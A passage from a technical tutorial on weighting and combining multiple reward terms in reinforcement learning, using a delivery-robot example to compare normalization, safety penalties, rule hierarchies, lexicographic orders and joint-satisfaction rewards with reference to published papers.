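5. **Retrain and compare the satisfaction rates.** The total reward is not enough. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, criticize an earlier method that maximizes a weighted sum because nobody can tell how far it met each requirement without inspecting the result. The designer should compare each rate with the best one from the single-requirement runs, over several seeds.

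The normalized scores are:

| Policy | Depot | Wet floor | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short route | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B: long route | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 | 1.92 |
| C: long route, driven slowly | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.75 | **2.65** |
| D: standing still | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

C now beats B by 0.73. By the same calculation as before, about 230 episodes per route are enough to tell them apart, compared with 8,600 under equal coefficients.

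C would also win without the wet-floor term, because the only slow policy in the table takes the dry route. By the definition used so far, the wet-floor requirement counts as dropped, even though the robot meets it. This changes if the robot can also drive slowly along the short route, with rates of 0.96, 0.70 and 0.99. That policy would score 1.73, below C's 2.65, but would win if the designer deleted the wet-floor term. Before concluding that a term is useless, the designer should check whether the comparison includes a policy that violates only that requirement.

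The range depends on which policies the designer considers. If the worst distance score came from a robot that deliberately drives at people, the range would be close to 1. Choosing the worst wet-floor score the same way would return all the weights to about 1, as in the equal-coefficient rule. The worst score should therefore come from a policy the robot might plausibly learn if the designer left out the requirement.

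### What a tiny range does to the weights

Standing still comes second in the table, ahead of B. It gets a full point for the last 0.04 of distance-keeping, as much as a policy gets for delivering 98 per cent of the parcels instead of none. C, which drives slowly, still scores highest, but the robot has to discover it first. Until then, standing still is the best policy it has found, and once it has learned to stand still, it no longer collects the experience from which it could discover C.

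A very cautious route can also outscore C. Suppose the robot moves so slowly that it never comes too close to anyone but delivers only 70 per cent of the parcels. Its normalized total is 2.68, slightly above C's 2.65, even though its guaranteed chance of meeting all three requirements is only 0.69, compared with 0.89 for C. With these weights, one percentage point of distance-keeping is worth 24.5 points of delivery, which few designers would call equal priority.

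Large weights also amplify noise. A term's variance grows with the square of its weight, so the distance term now accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in a comparison of B and C. That is acceptable because the two routes differ in distance. But A and B have the same distance rate, so the term only adds noise when comparing them. Telling A and B apart takes about 27 episodes per route with equal coefficients and about 240 with the range weights.

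Setting a floor on the range limits all of these effects. If the designer treats every range below 0.10 as 0.10, the distance weight falls from 25 to 10. C then scores 2.20, the creeping route 2.08, B 1.92 and D 1.40. Separating B from C takes about 270 episodes per route, slightly more than before, but separating A from B takes only about 50. By choosing this floor, the designer judges that a percentage point of distance-keeping is worth at most about ten points of delivery. Many methods, including the one in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), add a small constant to the divisor, but only to keep the calculation stable, and it would hardly change a range of 0.04.

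Small ranges are also hard to measure. If the designer runs A for 100 episodes, the standard error of its distance rate is about 0.02, half the range. An error of that size would change the weight to about 17 or 49, depending on its direction. With 2,000 episodes, an error of two standard errors would still leave the weight between about 20 and 32.

### Ranges that shift during training

An untrained robot might keep its distance in only 60 per cent of episodes, which would make the range 0.40 and the weight 2.5. If the training code recomputed the range as the robot improved, the weight could rise tenfold within one run. The robot would pursue a different objective at the end of the run than at the start, so a plot of its total reward would be hard to interpret.

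*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* scales each term using the lowest and highest returns observed so far during training, so a single outlier can stretch the range and shrink the term's influence for a long time. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* works from recorded data and takes the extremes only among runs with similar preference weights. This prevents runs that gave an objective little or no weight from setting the scale for runs that gave it more, but the same score can count differently in different parts of the data.

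For a designer who wants one robot and one set of priorities, it is simpler to estimate the ranges from finished runs, fix the weights and recompute them only between runs. The designer needs a new estimate if the retrained robot scores well outside the old range.

### One concern counted twice

Equal weights per term give equal priority only if each term represents a separate concern. Suppose the designer adds a second term for near misses, and it almost always fails in the same episodes as the distance term. Giving both a weight of 25 has the same effect as giving the distance term alone a weight of 50, and C's lead over standing still falls from 0.65 to 0.40. With four such terms, the distance weight is effectively 100, which is above the upper limit of 90, so the robot stands still.

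In one of Abdolmaleki and colleagues' experiments, a simulated humanoid imitates recorded human movement using five objectives that overlap in a similar way. One covers joint orientations, and another covers certain body positions together with joint angles. Giving the five terms equal priority therefore doesn't prioritize five independent aspects of the movement equally.

The remedy is to group the terms that express one concern and divide a single weight among them. Correlations between the terms can suggest which ones to group, but correlated terms can still express separate concerns. The wet-floor and distance scores, for example, both rise when the robot parks.

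### Running normalization of value targets: PopArt

Differences in scale also affect the critic's training. A network that predicts returns in the thousands for one requirement and in the hundredths for another will make most of its adjustments for the larger ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") for cases where the scale is unknown in advance and changes as the agent improves.

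PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, which are the returns that the critic should predict. The network learns the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ, and multiplying its output by σ and adding μ converts it back to the original units. Whenever μ and σ change to μ′ and σ′, the method adjusts the weights w and the bias b of the network's last layer:

w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

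This leaves all predictions in the original units unchanged. For example, if σ doubles from 1 to 2 while μ stays at 0, the last layer's output for some state falls from 6 to 3, and the prediction is still 2 × 3 = 6. Without the correction, one unusual target would alter the predictions for every state. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on a regression task with a very large target once every 1,000 samples. Rescaling without the correction led to high errors on the ordinary targets after each large one.

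In the main experiment, PopArt replaced reward clipping on 57 Atari games. Clipping had made a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man worth no more than a pellet, and with PopArt the agent learned to hunt ghosts. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 games, but much worse on some others. Clipping had changed the agent's objective, and in a few games the changed objective happened to produce higher scores.

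PopArt can balance requirements only if the critic has a separate output and separate statistics for each one. If the critic is trained only on their sum, PopArt divides the whole return by one number, so a requirement that contributed one per cent of the total still contributes one per cent.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on many games at once, with one critic output per game. They normalized the updates of both the critic and the policy so that each game had a similar influence. This raised the agent's median score over 57 Atari games from 59.7 to 110.7 per cent of human performance with clipped rewards, and from 0.3 to 107.0 per cent without clipping.

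These results don't carry over directly to several requirements within one task. Multiplying all the rewards in one game by ten doesn't change the best way to play it, so normalization changes only how fast the agent learns each game. The robot's requirements compete within the same episode, so multiplying the reward for one of them can change which route is best. To keep the chosen weights, the designer can train the critics on normalized targets but must convert their predictions back to the original units before computing the weighted sum. If the predictions stay normalized in the policy update, the requirements get equal influence instead, and their weights drift as described above.

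*Observe and Look Further* (2018) later found that replacing its own method with PopArt made overall results on Atari significantly worse. The paper suggests that, because its training data contained highly rewarding states from the start, large updates may have damaged the network before PopArt's running statistics had adapted.

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, show that dividing by an obvious measure of spread can go wrong. The standard deviation of the rewards ignores a constant added to every reward, although that constant can have a large effect on returns. The standard deviation of the returns can't distinguish a smooth sequence from an erratic one that is harder to predict. They instead divide the critic's errors by σ, where

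σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E[G²]

R is the reward, G is the return, and γ varies because it drops to 0 at the end of an episode. An agent with several critic outputs uses a separate σ for each one.

Two of their precautions matter for safety requirements that are rarely violated. Before the first violation, the term has never varied and its σ is 0, so they keep the divisor from falling below about 0.01. They also add the first violation to the statistics before the network learns from it, because the update could otherwise be enormous.

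### Preferences as limits on policy change

Abdolmaleki and colleagues remove the dependence on scale by not adding the rewards at all. Their method, MO-MPO, trains a separate critic for each objective and uses it to work out how that objective alone would change the current policy. The change may not exceed a limit εₖ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For objective k, the improved distribution over actions is proportional to

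π(a|s) × exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ)

where π is the current policy, Qₖ is the expected return for that objective after taking action a in state s, and ηₖ is a temperature that the method calculates from the limit. The new policy is then a fit to the distributions of all the objectives together. Multiplying one reward by 20 also multiplies its temperature by 20, and the two cancel out. The designer states preferences through the ratios of the limits, and a limit of 0 switches an objective off.

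In a small test with three actions and two objectives, the weighted sum with equal weights and MO-MPO with equal limits both chose the compromise action. The researchers then multiplied the first reward by 20. The weighted sum switched to the best action for the first objective, even when the weights favoured the second by 0.9 to 0.1. MO-MPO's choices stayed the same.

The advantage also appeared in a harder task, where a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. When the researchers multiplied the energy penalty by ten, agents trained with MO-MPO still ran well, but agents trained on weighted sums no longer did. On the movement-imitation task, however, the weighted sums covered a slightly larger set of trade-offs by the paper's measure, although the researchers thought their own method's movements looked better.

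Equal limits give the objectives equal influence, but the agent may still satisfy some better than others. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend equal limits when all objectives are equally important, and used them in tasks where the objectives were mostly compatible. When a task has penalties, they advise giving the task objective a higher limit than the penalties, to avoid the inaction trap described earlier. The delivery robot has two safety requirements that favour parking and only one that favours moving, so equal limits would be a risky starting point.

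The method can also amplify noise. The temperature adapts to the size of the differences in Qₖ, so a requirement can still use its full share of the policy change when its true gain is tiny. Much of that change may then come from the critic's errors.

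## Choosing weights that put safety before the goal

Under equal priority, the delivery robot may still break a safety requirement slightly more often if this brings enough extra deliveries. A designer who puts safety first usually tries to prevent this by making the penalty for a violation very large. The necessary size depends on how much reward the agent can earn before the violation and on whether it can do its task without any risk.

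### The smallest sufficient penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate the penalty for deterministic environments, in which each action has only one possible outcome. In their example, a car is approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a violation follows within H steps of entering one, whatever the agent does. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state.

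Every step before a violation pays a reward between rₘᵢₙ and rₘₐₓ, and every step after it pays −C. At best, an unsafe action earns the maximum for H steps and −C from then on, which gives a return of

[rₘₐₓ(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever. Even if it earns only the minimum reward at every step, its return is rₘᵢₙ/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if this worst case exceeds the best case for the unsafe action. Solving for C gives

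C > (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)/γᴴ − rₘₐₓ

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is as follows.

| Steps until the violation (H) | Penalty per step (C) | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The penalty can be as small as 0.11 only because the agent receives it at every step forever. A single penalty at the moment of the violation would have to be C/(1 − γ), which is 100 times as large. The bound rises steeply with H because discounting shrinks late penalties.

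The penalty C needed also depends on the range of the ordinary rewards. If they lie between 0.5 and 1, the bound for H = 10 is negative, so the agent avoids violations even without a penalty, because a violation would stop these rewards. Simulated walking robots often get such steady rewards from an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step without a fall. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their tests so that the task reward would not already contain the safety requirement. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0, C has to exceed 1.11. With a smaller penalty, the agent could benefit from a violation that ends an episode with negative rewards, like the robot that hit the wall to escape the crowded corridor.

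Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or hitting their heads. The agent learned a model of its environment, used it to look 10 steps ahead, and set C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. It matched or exceeded the returns of several safe-learning methods that did not learn a model, with far fewer violations. The theorem behind the method assumes that the agent plans for the worst outcome its model considers possible. In practice, averaging over the predicted outcomes worked better, so the tests are stronger evidence for the size of the penalty than for the guarantee.

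### When a larger penalty does no harm

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large penalty for failure can keep the agent safe without distorting how it pursues the goal. Above a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure and is the best of all the policies that do, so raising the penalty further does not change which policies are optimal.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

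- The environment is deterministic.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever.
- Once the agent has left the states from which it can avoid failure, failure follows within some fixed maximum time.

A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on the penalty's size. Raising the penalty lowers only the returns of policies that fail, and eventually all of those returns fall below that of the best safe policy.

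The threshold that the penalty must exceed grows exponentially with the time to failure, as in the bound of Thomas and colleagues. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf that loses reward while it drives and gains reward while it falls. With the paper's values for the other quantities, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes as long as the agent's planning horizon, which is the time over which discounting reduces a reward to 37 per cent. If the fall takes five times as long, the penalty must exceed 295.

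The other reward terms also affect the threshold. In a second example, a satellite has to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 for being in the target orbit, any positive penalty for failure is enough, because a satellite that is bound to fail collects no reward before it does. If the satellite earns 1 whenever it is near the right height, regardless of its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because it can collect rewards while heading for failure. If the reward instead consists only of deductions for high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to be 136, because some safe manoeuvres now incur large deductions.

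A designer can therefore often reduce the required penalty by changing the other rewards. Another way to reduce it is to penalize the first state from which failure is unavoidable instead of the failure itself, as Massiani and colleagues recommend. If this moves the penalty from 500 steps after the mistake to 100 steps after it, the bound in the table falls from 151 to 1.73. The designer has to be sure that failure is unavoidable from that state, or the penalty will also discourage safe behaviour.

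### When every policy carries some risk

The delivery robot doesn't meet these assumptions. All three policies that move the robot risk a violation, and only standing still is certain to avoid one. If the depot has a weight of 1 and both safety requirements have weight W, the best policy changes with W as follows:

| Safety weight W | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | A: short route |
| 0.17 to 0.67 | B: long route |
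| 0.67 to 45.5 | C: long route, driven slowly |
| Above 45.5 | D: standing still |

The weights now have an upper limit as well as a lower one. The upper limit is the delivery rate that C would give up by parking, 0.91, divided by the sum of its two violation rates, 0.02, which gives 45.5. If C's violation rates were ten times lower, the limit would be 455. As the risk approaches zero, the limit grows without bound and the theorem applies again. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect large penalties to do harm when every policy has some risk of failure, and they suggest limiting the risk directly.

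With discounting, a larger penalty can make the agent choose the more dangerous option. Suppose one action leads to an immediate violation with probability 0.02, and another leads to a violation 100 steps later with probability 0.03. With γ = 0.99, the second risk counts as only 0.011, so the agent prefers the second action if the two are otherwise equal. Raising the penalty strengthens this preference. Leaving violations undiscounted fixes the problem.

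Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to environments with random outcomes, but it doesn't work as it stands. They assume that an action whose risk is at least p leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula gives a usable penalty only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But they also note that q can't be greater than p. Since γᴴ is less than 1, qγᴴ can't be greater than p either, so the formula never gives a usable penalty.

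A designer also can't use a fixed penalty to set a tolerated level of risk. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns 1 and then leads to failure. The designer tolerates failure in 10 per cent of episodes, so the best permitted policy takes the risky action one time in ten. But the agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions are equally good, so the agent may mix them in any proportion, including one that exceeds the 10 per cent limit.

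### More than two levels of priority

Designers often rank several rules. A self-driving car should avoid collisions first, then stay off the shoulder, then keep to the speed limits. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for weights that preserve such a ranking. With N rules, numbered from the most important to the least, a trajectory (one planned course of the car) receives

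R = Σᵢ [aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N]

Here ρᵢ is the robustness of rule i, a signed number that measures how much the trajectory meets or violates the rule. The step function is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. The weights go from aᴺ for the most important rule down to a for the least important. The number a must be greater than 2, and each robustness must lie between −a/2 and a/2. The second term is the average robustness of all the rules, and it ranks trajectories that meet the same rules.

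For three rules and a = 2.01, the value used in the paper's driving tests, the weights are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01.

| Rules met | Sum of weights |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 14.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 12.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 10.13 |
| 1 only | 8.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 6.05 |
| 2 only | 4.04 |
| 3 only | 2.01 |
| None | 0 |

Meeting the first rule adds more to the reward than meeting the other two together. The tie-break, average robustness, never overturns the ranking, because neighbouring rows differ by at least 2.01 and the average robustness of two trajectories differs by at most 2.01. It could differ by that much only if the lower-ranked trajectory met every rule by the widest margin, and then it would not be lower-ranked. For plain pass-or-fail scores, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would be enough. The larger weights are needed only to keep the tie-break from changing the ranking.

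In the driving tests, about 7 to 10 times a second, a planner generated 7,776 candidate trajectories, picked the one with the highest reward and refined it. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the planner steered across the dashed line into the next lane. When that lane was occupied, it used the shoulder, and when its own car was moving slowly enough to stop, it stopped and broke the minimum-speed rule. The same settings worked in every scenario.

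The weights double with each additional rule. 32-bit floating-point numbers have a precision of about one part in 17 million, so with more than about two dozen rules, the smallest weights start to disappear in rounding.

Priorities can also change with the situation. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car with penalties for colliding, leaving its lane and leaving the road. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the last two penalties fall to a tenth of their usual size and the collision penalty stays the same. This makes the collision penalty ten times as large relative to the other two without increasing any penalty. In the experiments, the simulator signalled when the lane was blocked. A real car would have to detect this itself, and a false alarm would reduce the lane and road penalties when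 they should apply in full.

### Ranking episodes and ranking policies

Veer and colleagues rank single trajectories whose outcome the planner is assumed to know, and they leave uncertainty to future work. A learning agent maximizes an average over many episodes, and the same weights then no longer guarantee the ranking. Put the wet floor first, distance second and the depot third, and leave out the tie-break. The average rewards of the robot's policies are

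| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| A: short route | 11.53 |
| B: long route | 13.79 |
| C: long route, driven slowly | **13.87** |
| D: standing still | 12.16 |

C scores highest, although D is better on both safety requirements. An episode with a wet-floor violation always scores less than one without, but C has such a violation in only 1 episode out of 100. This lowers its average score by 0.08, while its deliveries add 1.83.

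Most designers would be happy with C, but the same arithmetic allows trade-offs they may not want. The wet-floor weight is only about four times the depot weight, so the robot would take a different route that raised deliveries from 91 to 96 per cent and lowered the dry rate from 99 to 98 per cent. A designer who wants a higher ratio has to choose it themselves, because the ranking formula doesn't provide one.

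A lexicographic objective ranks the policies themselves, one requirement at a time. The agent first maximizes the probability of meeting the most important requirement. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it then maximizes the probability of meeting the second, and so on. For the delivery robot, this selects policy D whichever safety requirement comes first, because a satisfaction rate of 1 ranks above 0.99 regardless of the number of deliveries.

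Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, translate lexicographic objectives into a single reward that ordinary learning algorithms can maximize. One of their examples shows how much the order matters. A robot on a grid must keep visiting certain fields and avoid hazards, but each move may carry it one square or two. If two-square moves have a probability of one half, the results are

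| First priority | Keeps visiting the fields | Avoids hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100% | 75% |
| Safety | 50% | 100% |

On another grid in the same paper, the robot can meet all its requirements with certainty, and the order makes no difference.

If there are finitely many policies, a large enough weight has the same effect as a strict order. In another example by Hahn and colleagues, an agent can flip two biased coins together up to four times. The first coin should never land heads, and the second should land heads at least once. One flip has a 1/12 chance of spoiling the first objective and a 1/4 chance of achieving the second, so the agent never flips if the first weight is more than three times the second, just as it wouldn't under a strict order. For the delivery robot, the corresponding weight is 45.5. The designer usually can't know the required weight in advance, because it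 depends on how small the differences in safety between policies are.

Measurement noise is a further problem for strict orders. B and C have the same wet-floor rate, 0.99, so the distance requirement should decide between them. But after 1,000 episodes of each, the measured wet-floor rates have standard errors of about 0.003 and will rarely be exactly equal, so chance will usually decide instead of distance. Treating small differences as ties solves this. A designer who considers 0.99 safe enough can go further and choose the policy with the most deliveries among those that reach 0.99 on both safety requirements, which is C.

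### Hierarchical shaping

Strict priorities can also leave an agent with little to learn from, because it gets no credit for the goal until it behaves safely. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, address this with hierarchical potential-based reward shaping, which gives the agent feedback at every step. They sort requirements into safety, target (the goal) and comfort, such as smooth steering. Each one gets a score between 0 and 1 for the current state. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, and the others can rise gradually. With one requirement of each kind, and scores s, t and c, the potential of a state is

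Ψ = s + s×t + s×t×c

Progress towards the goal counts only while the agent is safe, and comfort counts more as the agent approaches the goal. At each step the agent receives the change in Ψ, plus a base reward of 1 when it is at the goal. A safety violation ends the episode.

Berducci and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the shaping leaves the optimal policy for the base reward unchanged. The base reward is zero both for a robot that parks and for one that drives into a person, so it doesn't rank parking above the collision. If the agent has to reach the goal only once, the base reward rewards the probability of reaching it before any violation. This criterion is close to the conjunction of all the safety and goal requirements, and comfort has no effect on the optimal policy. It would select C for the delivery robot if the violations are independent.

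But the proof has a gap. Over an episode, the changes in Ψ add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. They leave the ranking of policies unchanged only if every final state has the same potential, and the published formula doesn't ensure this. As written, it gives extra reward to episodes that end safely. The proof also doesn't cover the discount factor of 0.99 that Berducci and colleagues list for four of their tasks. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

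They trained agents on eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each and tested every agent in 50 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes that met both the safety and the target requirements. The equal weights were all 1, and the decreasing weights were 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort.

| Task | Expert-designed reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
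| Cart-pole with obstacle | 78% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 72% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker | 99% | 40% | 43% | 96% |
| Walker on rough ground | 29% | 3% | 3% | 85% |
| Driving alone | 74% | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Following a car | 97% | 73% | 81% | 99% |
| Four-legged robot | 96% | 73% | 7% | 90% |
| Humanoid | 99% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Fixed weights did about as well as HPRS on three tasks and much worse on the walkers and the humanoid. The paper reports that HPRS came within 5 per cent of the best method on every task, using a score that also includes comfort. On safety and target alone, the expert-designed reward scored 25 points higher than HPRS for the humanoid. On the lunar lander, 91 per cent of episodes were safe with HPRS and 98 per cent with the expert-designed reward, though agents trained with the expert-designed reward landed on the pad less often.

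*HPRS* also reports that the walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 80 per cent of the time with the comfort terms and 33 per cent without them. For the cart-pole and the lunar lander, removing the comfort terms made almost no difference to comfort, so those terms may have been ignored. In the driving task, the comfort terms competed with each other. Adding them raised the time the car spent below the maximum speed from 36 to 99 per cent, but cut the time it spent above the minimum speed from 89 to 48 per cent.

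Berducci and colleagues tested at most seven requirements and regard larger numbers of conflicting ones as an open problem. A designer who doesn't want safety to depend on the shaping can remove safety from the reward and treat it as a constraint. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does this and applies the same kind of shaping only to target and comfort requirements.

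### Timid agents and unstable training

The main objection to large penalties is that they make agents too timid to pursue the goal, or make training unstable. When every useful policy carries some risk, a large enough penalty makes timidity optimal. For the delivery robot, parking earns the most reward if the safety weight is above 45.5, and better training won't change that. When a safe and useful policy exists, the theorem of Massiani and colleagues shows that timidity isn't optimal, so any timidity must come from the learning process.

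Thomas and colleagues observed such an effect when they set C by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent took longer to learn to earn rewards. They regard this trade-off as expected, and it may be acceptable if violations during training have serious consequences.

Neural networks make the problem worse. The theorem treats the value of each state separately, but a network that learns a very low value for one state also tends to lower its estimates for similar states. A car just slow enough to stop is in nearly the same state as one slightly too fast, so the agent may learn to avoid both states. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis no longer holds in this case, and leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety.

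The size of the penalty also affects accuracy. With H = 500, the single penalty is about 15,100, while the agent can earn at most 100 from the ordinary rewards. A one per cent error in the estimated penalty is then larger than everything the agent could gain from the goal.

The best response is to use the smallest sufficient penalty, as Massiani and colleagues advise, and to shorten the delay between mistake and punishment so that a smaller penalty is enough. They also cite a benchmark in which agents trained with penalties found safe and useful policies and outperformed some algorithms designed for constraints. Large penalties therefore don't always fail, but Roy and colleagues found only a narrow range of workable penalties, so success can depend on careful tuning.

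Even a modest preference for safety can sharply reduce how often the goal is met. For the four-legged robot in the *HPRS* experiments, changing from equal to decreasing weights made the safety weight only twice the target weight. The share of safe episodes rose from 85 to 94 per cent, but the share that also reached the target fell from 73 to 7 per cent. The change also halved the weight of comfort relative to the target, which should, if anything, have helped the robot reach it. A designer who raises a safety weight should therefore check how often the goal is met after each increase, even when the weights still look moderate.

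## When no weights will do: other ways to combine requirements

Changing the weights helps only if some set of weights makes the desired policy the best one. Sometimes no such set exists, and the designer has to combine the requirements in another way.

### Requirements met separately but never together

Suppose the delivery robot has only two requirements, to reach the depot and to stay off the wet floor, and can choose between two new routes. The door route passes through a fire door that is open in 45 per cent of episodes. The robot arrives dry if the door is open and gets stuck in a puddle if it is shut. The lift route uses a faulty lift. Half the time it opens onto a wet floor beside the depot, and the other half it stops between floors, so the robot stays dry but delivers nothing.

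| Satisfaction rate | Door route | Lift route |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches depot | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Stays off wet floor | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Both in the same episode | 0.45 | 0 |

With weights w₁ and w₂, the door route scores 0.45(w₁ + w₂) and the lift route scores 0.5(w₁ + w₂). The lift route scores higher for all positive weights, although it never meets both requirements. Hammond and colleagues give a similar example in which one action has the best weighted sum for every choice of weights, but a different action is best for meeting the requirements together.

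The weighted sum fails here because it ignores which failures coincide. Any rule based only on the separate rates has the same flaw. For example, minimizing the largest shortfall or setting a minimum for each rate still selects the lift route, because it is better on both rates. To rank the door route higher, the reward has to combine the requirements within each episode, before averaging.

Hammond and colleagues don't claim that the conjunction is always the better aim. If a parcel that arrives on wet wheels is still worth something, the lift route may be the right choice. The conjunction is itself a requirement, so a designer can also mix the two aims by giving it its own term in the sum. With a weight of 1 on each separate term and v on the conjunction, the door route scores 0.90 + 0.45v and the lift route scores 1.00, so the door route scores higher when v exceeds 0.22.

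The problem is most serious when no policy is reliable. If some policy meets both requirements in 99 per cent of episodes, then by the failure-rate bound given earlier, the policy with the highest expected reward under equal weights meets both in at least 98 per cent.

### Compromises that no weights select

Now suppose the lift is out of order. The robot can take the door route, drive straight through the puddle, or park. Driving through the puddle always reaches the depot and never stays dry, so its rates are (1, 0). Parking has rates (0, 1), and the door route has (0.45, 0.45). Since only the ratio of the weights matters, let the depot weight be w and the wet-floor weight 1 − w. The three policies then score

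puddle = w

parking = 1 − w

door = 0.45

At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so the door route never wins. The robot drops the wet-floor requirement if w is above 0.5 and the depot requirement if w is below 0.5. A strict order of priority would also make it drop one of the two.

On a graph with one rate on each axis, a straight line joins the points for the puddle and parking. A weighted sum can never select a policy below that line, and the door route lies below it. If the fire door were open in 55 per cent of episodes, the door route would lie above the line, but the weighted sum would still select it only for w between 0.45 and 0.55. In the earlier case, no distance weight made slow driving the best policy for the same geometric reason.

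A robot that tossed a coin to choose between the puddle and parking would have rates of (0.5, 0.5), the same as the lift route. It would beat the door route on both rates but never meet both requirements at once. But the robot never needs to toss a coin to maximize a weighted sum, because at least one deterministic policy always achieves the highest sum, as Hammond and colleagues note.

### A single reward for joint satisfaction

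The most direct remedy is to give a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if every requirement held and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability that all the requirements hold, so the door route scores 0.45 and the lift route 0. The designer doesn't have to choose weights or units.

For the original robot with three requirements, this reward favours the slow long route (C) over the same route at normal speed (B), if failures are independent. It also stops the robot from dropping the distance requirement. Without that requirement, B would score higher, at 0.921 to 0.901.

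The drawback is that the joint reward is sparse. Suppose an untrained agent meets each of three requirements in 10 per cent of episodes, independently. A sum of three pass-or-fail terms is then nonzero in 27 per cent of episodes, while the joint reward is nonzero in only 0.1 per cent. The joint reward is also a weak signal for telling good policies apart. Distinguishing B from C takes about 12,400 episodes per route, compared with 8,600 under equal coefficients.

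A joint reward can also lead an agent to drop requirements. Once the robot touches the wet floor, nothing it does can earn the reward, so it has no reason to keep its distance from people for the rest of the episode. If one requirement is impossible to meet, every policy scores 0 and the agent has no reason to meet the others. The car that must either cross a blocked area or leave its lane would score no lower if it hit a wall. Adding small separate terms to the joint reward prevents both problems.

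Runs without a fixed end bring back the discounting problem from the first section, where a slow but reliable policy scored too low. Hammond and colleagues avoid it by translating each formula into an automaton that tracks progress towards satisfying the formula. The agent earns 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, and discounting applies only at those moments, so slow progress does not lower the return. With a discount factor close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return also has the highest weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities, and speed matters only between policies that tie on that sum. A designer who wants all the requirements met together can enter their conjunction as one formula.

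Standard learning rules can fail with this kind of discounting. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can try for the goal or wait, and both actions have a true value of 1. After two lucky successes, the estimate for trying is 1.45. Waiting leads back to the same state without any discount, so its estimate also rises above 1. The estimate for waiting can then never fall, because each update uses the inflated estimate. Hammond and colleagues therefore delay most updates until a reward arrives. In their tests on small random problems, the learned policies still fell short of the best achievable weighted sum by 0.01 to 0.54 on average, depending on the size of the problem.

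### The minimum of the robustness values

An agent that rarely succeeds can learn more from near misses. Robustness measures them. For "never", it is the smallest safety margin at any time in the episode, and for "reach", it is the closest the agent came to the goal, measured against the required distance. The robustness of the conjunction is the lowest of the separate values:

ρ = min(ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₙ)

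If ρ is positive, every requirement holds, and if it is negative, at least one fails. A wide margin on one requirement therefore can't make up for a violation of another.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, trained robots on this reward. In a simulation, a three-jointed arm had to move to within 0.2 of a goal, stay there, and keep out of two round obstacles. If d is the distance to the goal, dᵢ the distance to the centre of obstacle i and Rᵢ its radius, the reward is the lowest of these three values:

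- goal: the maximum over t of the minimum over t′ ≥ t of 0.2 − d(t′)
- obstacle 1: the minimum over t of d₁(t) − R₁
- obstacle 2: the minimum over t of d₂(t) − R₂

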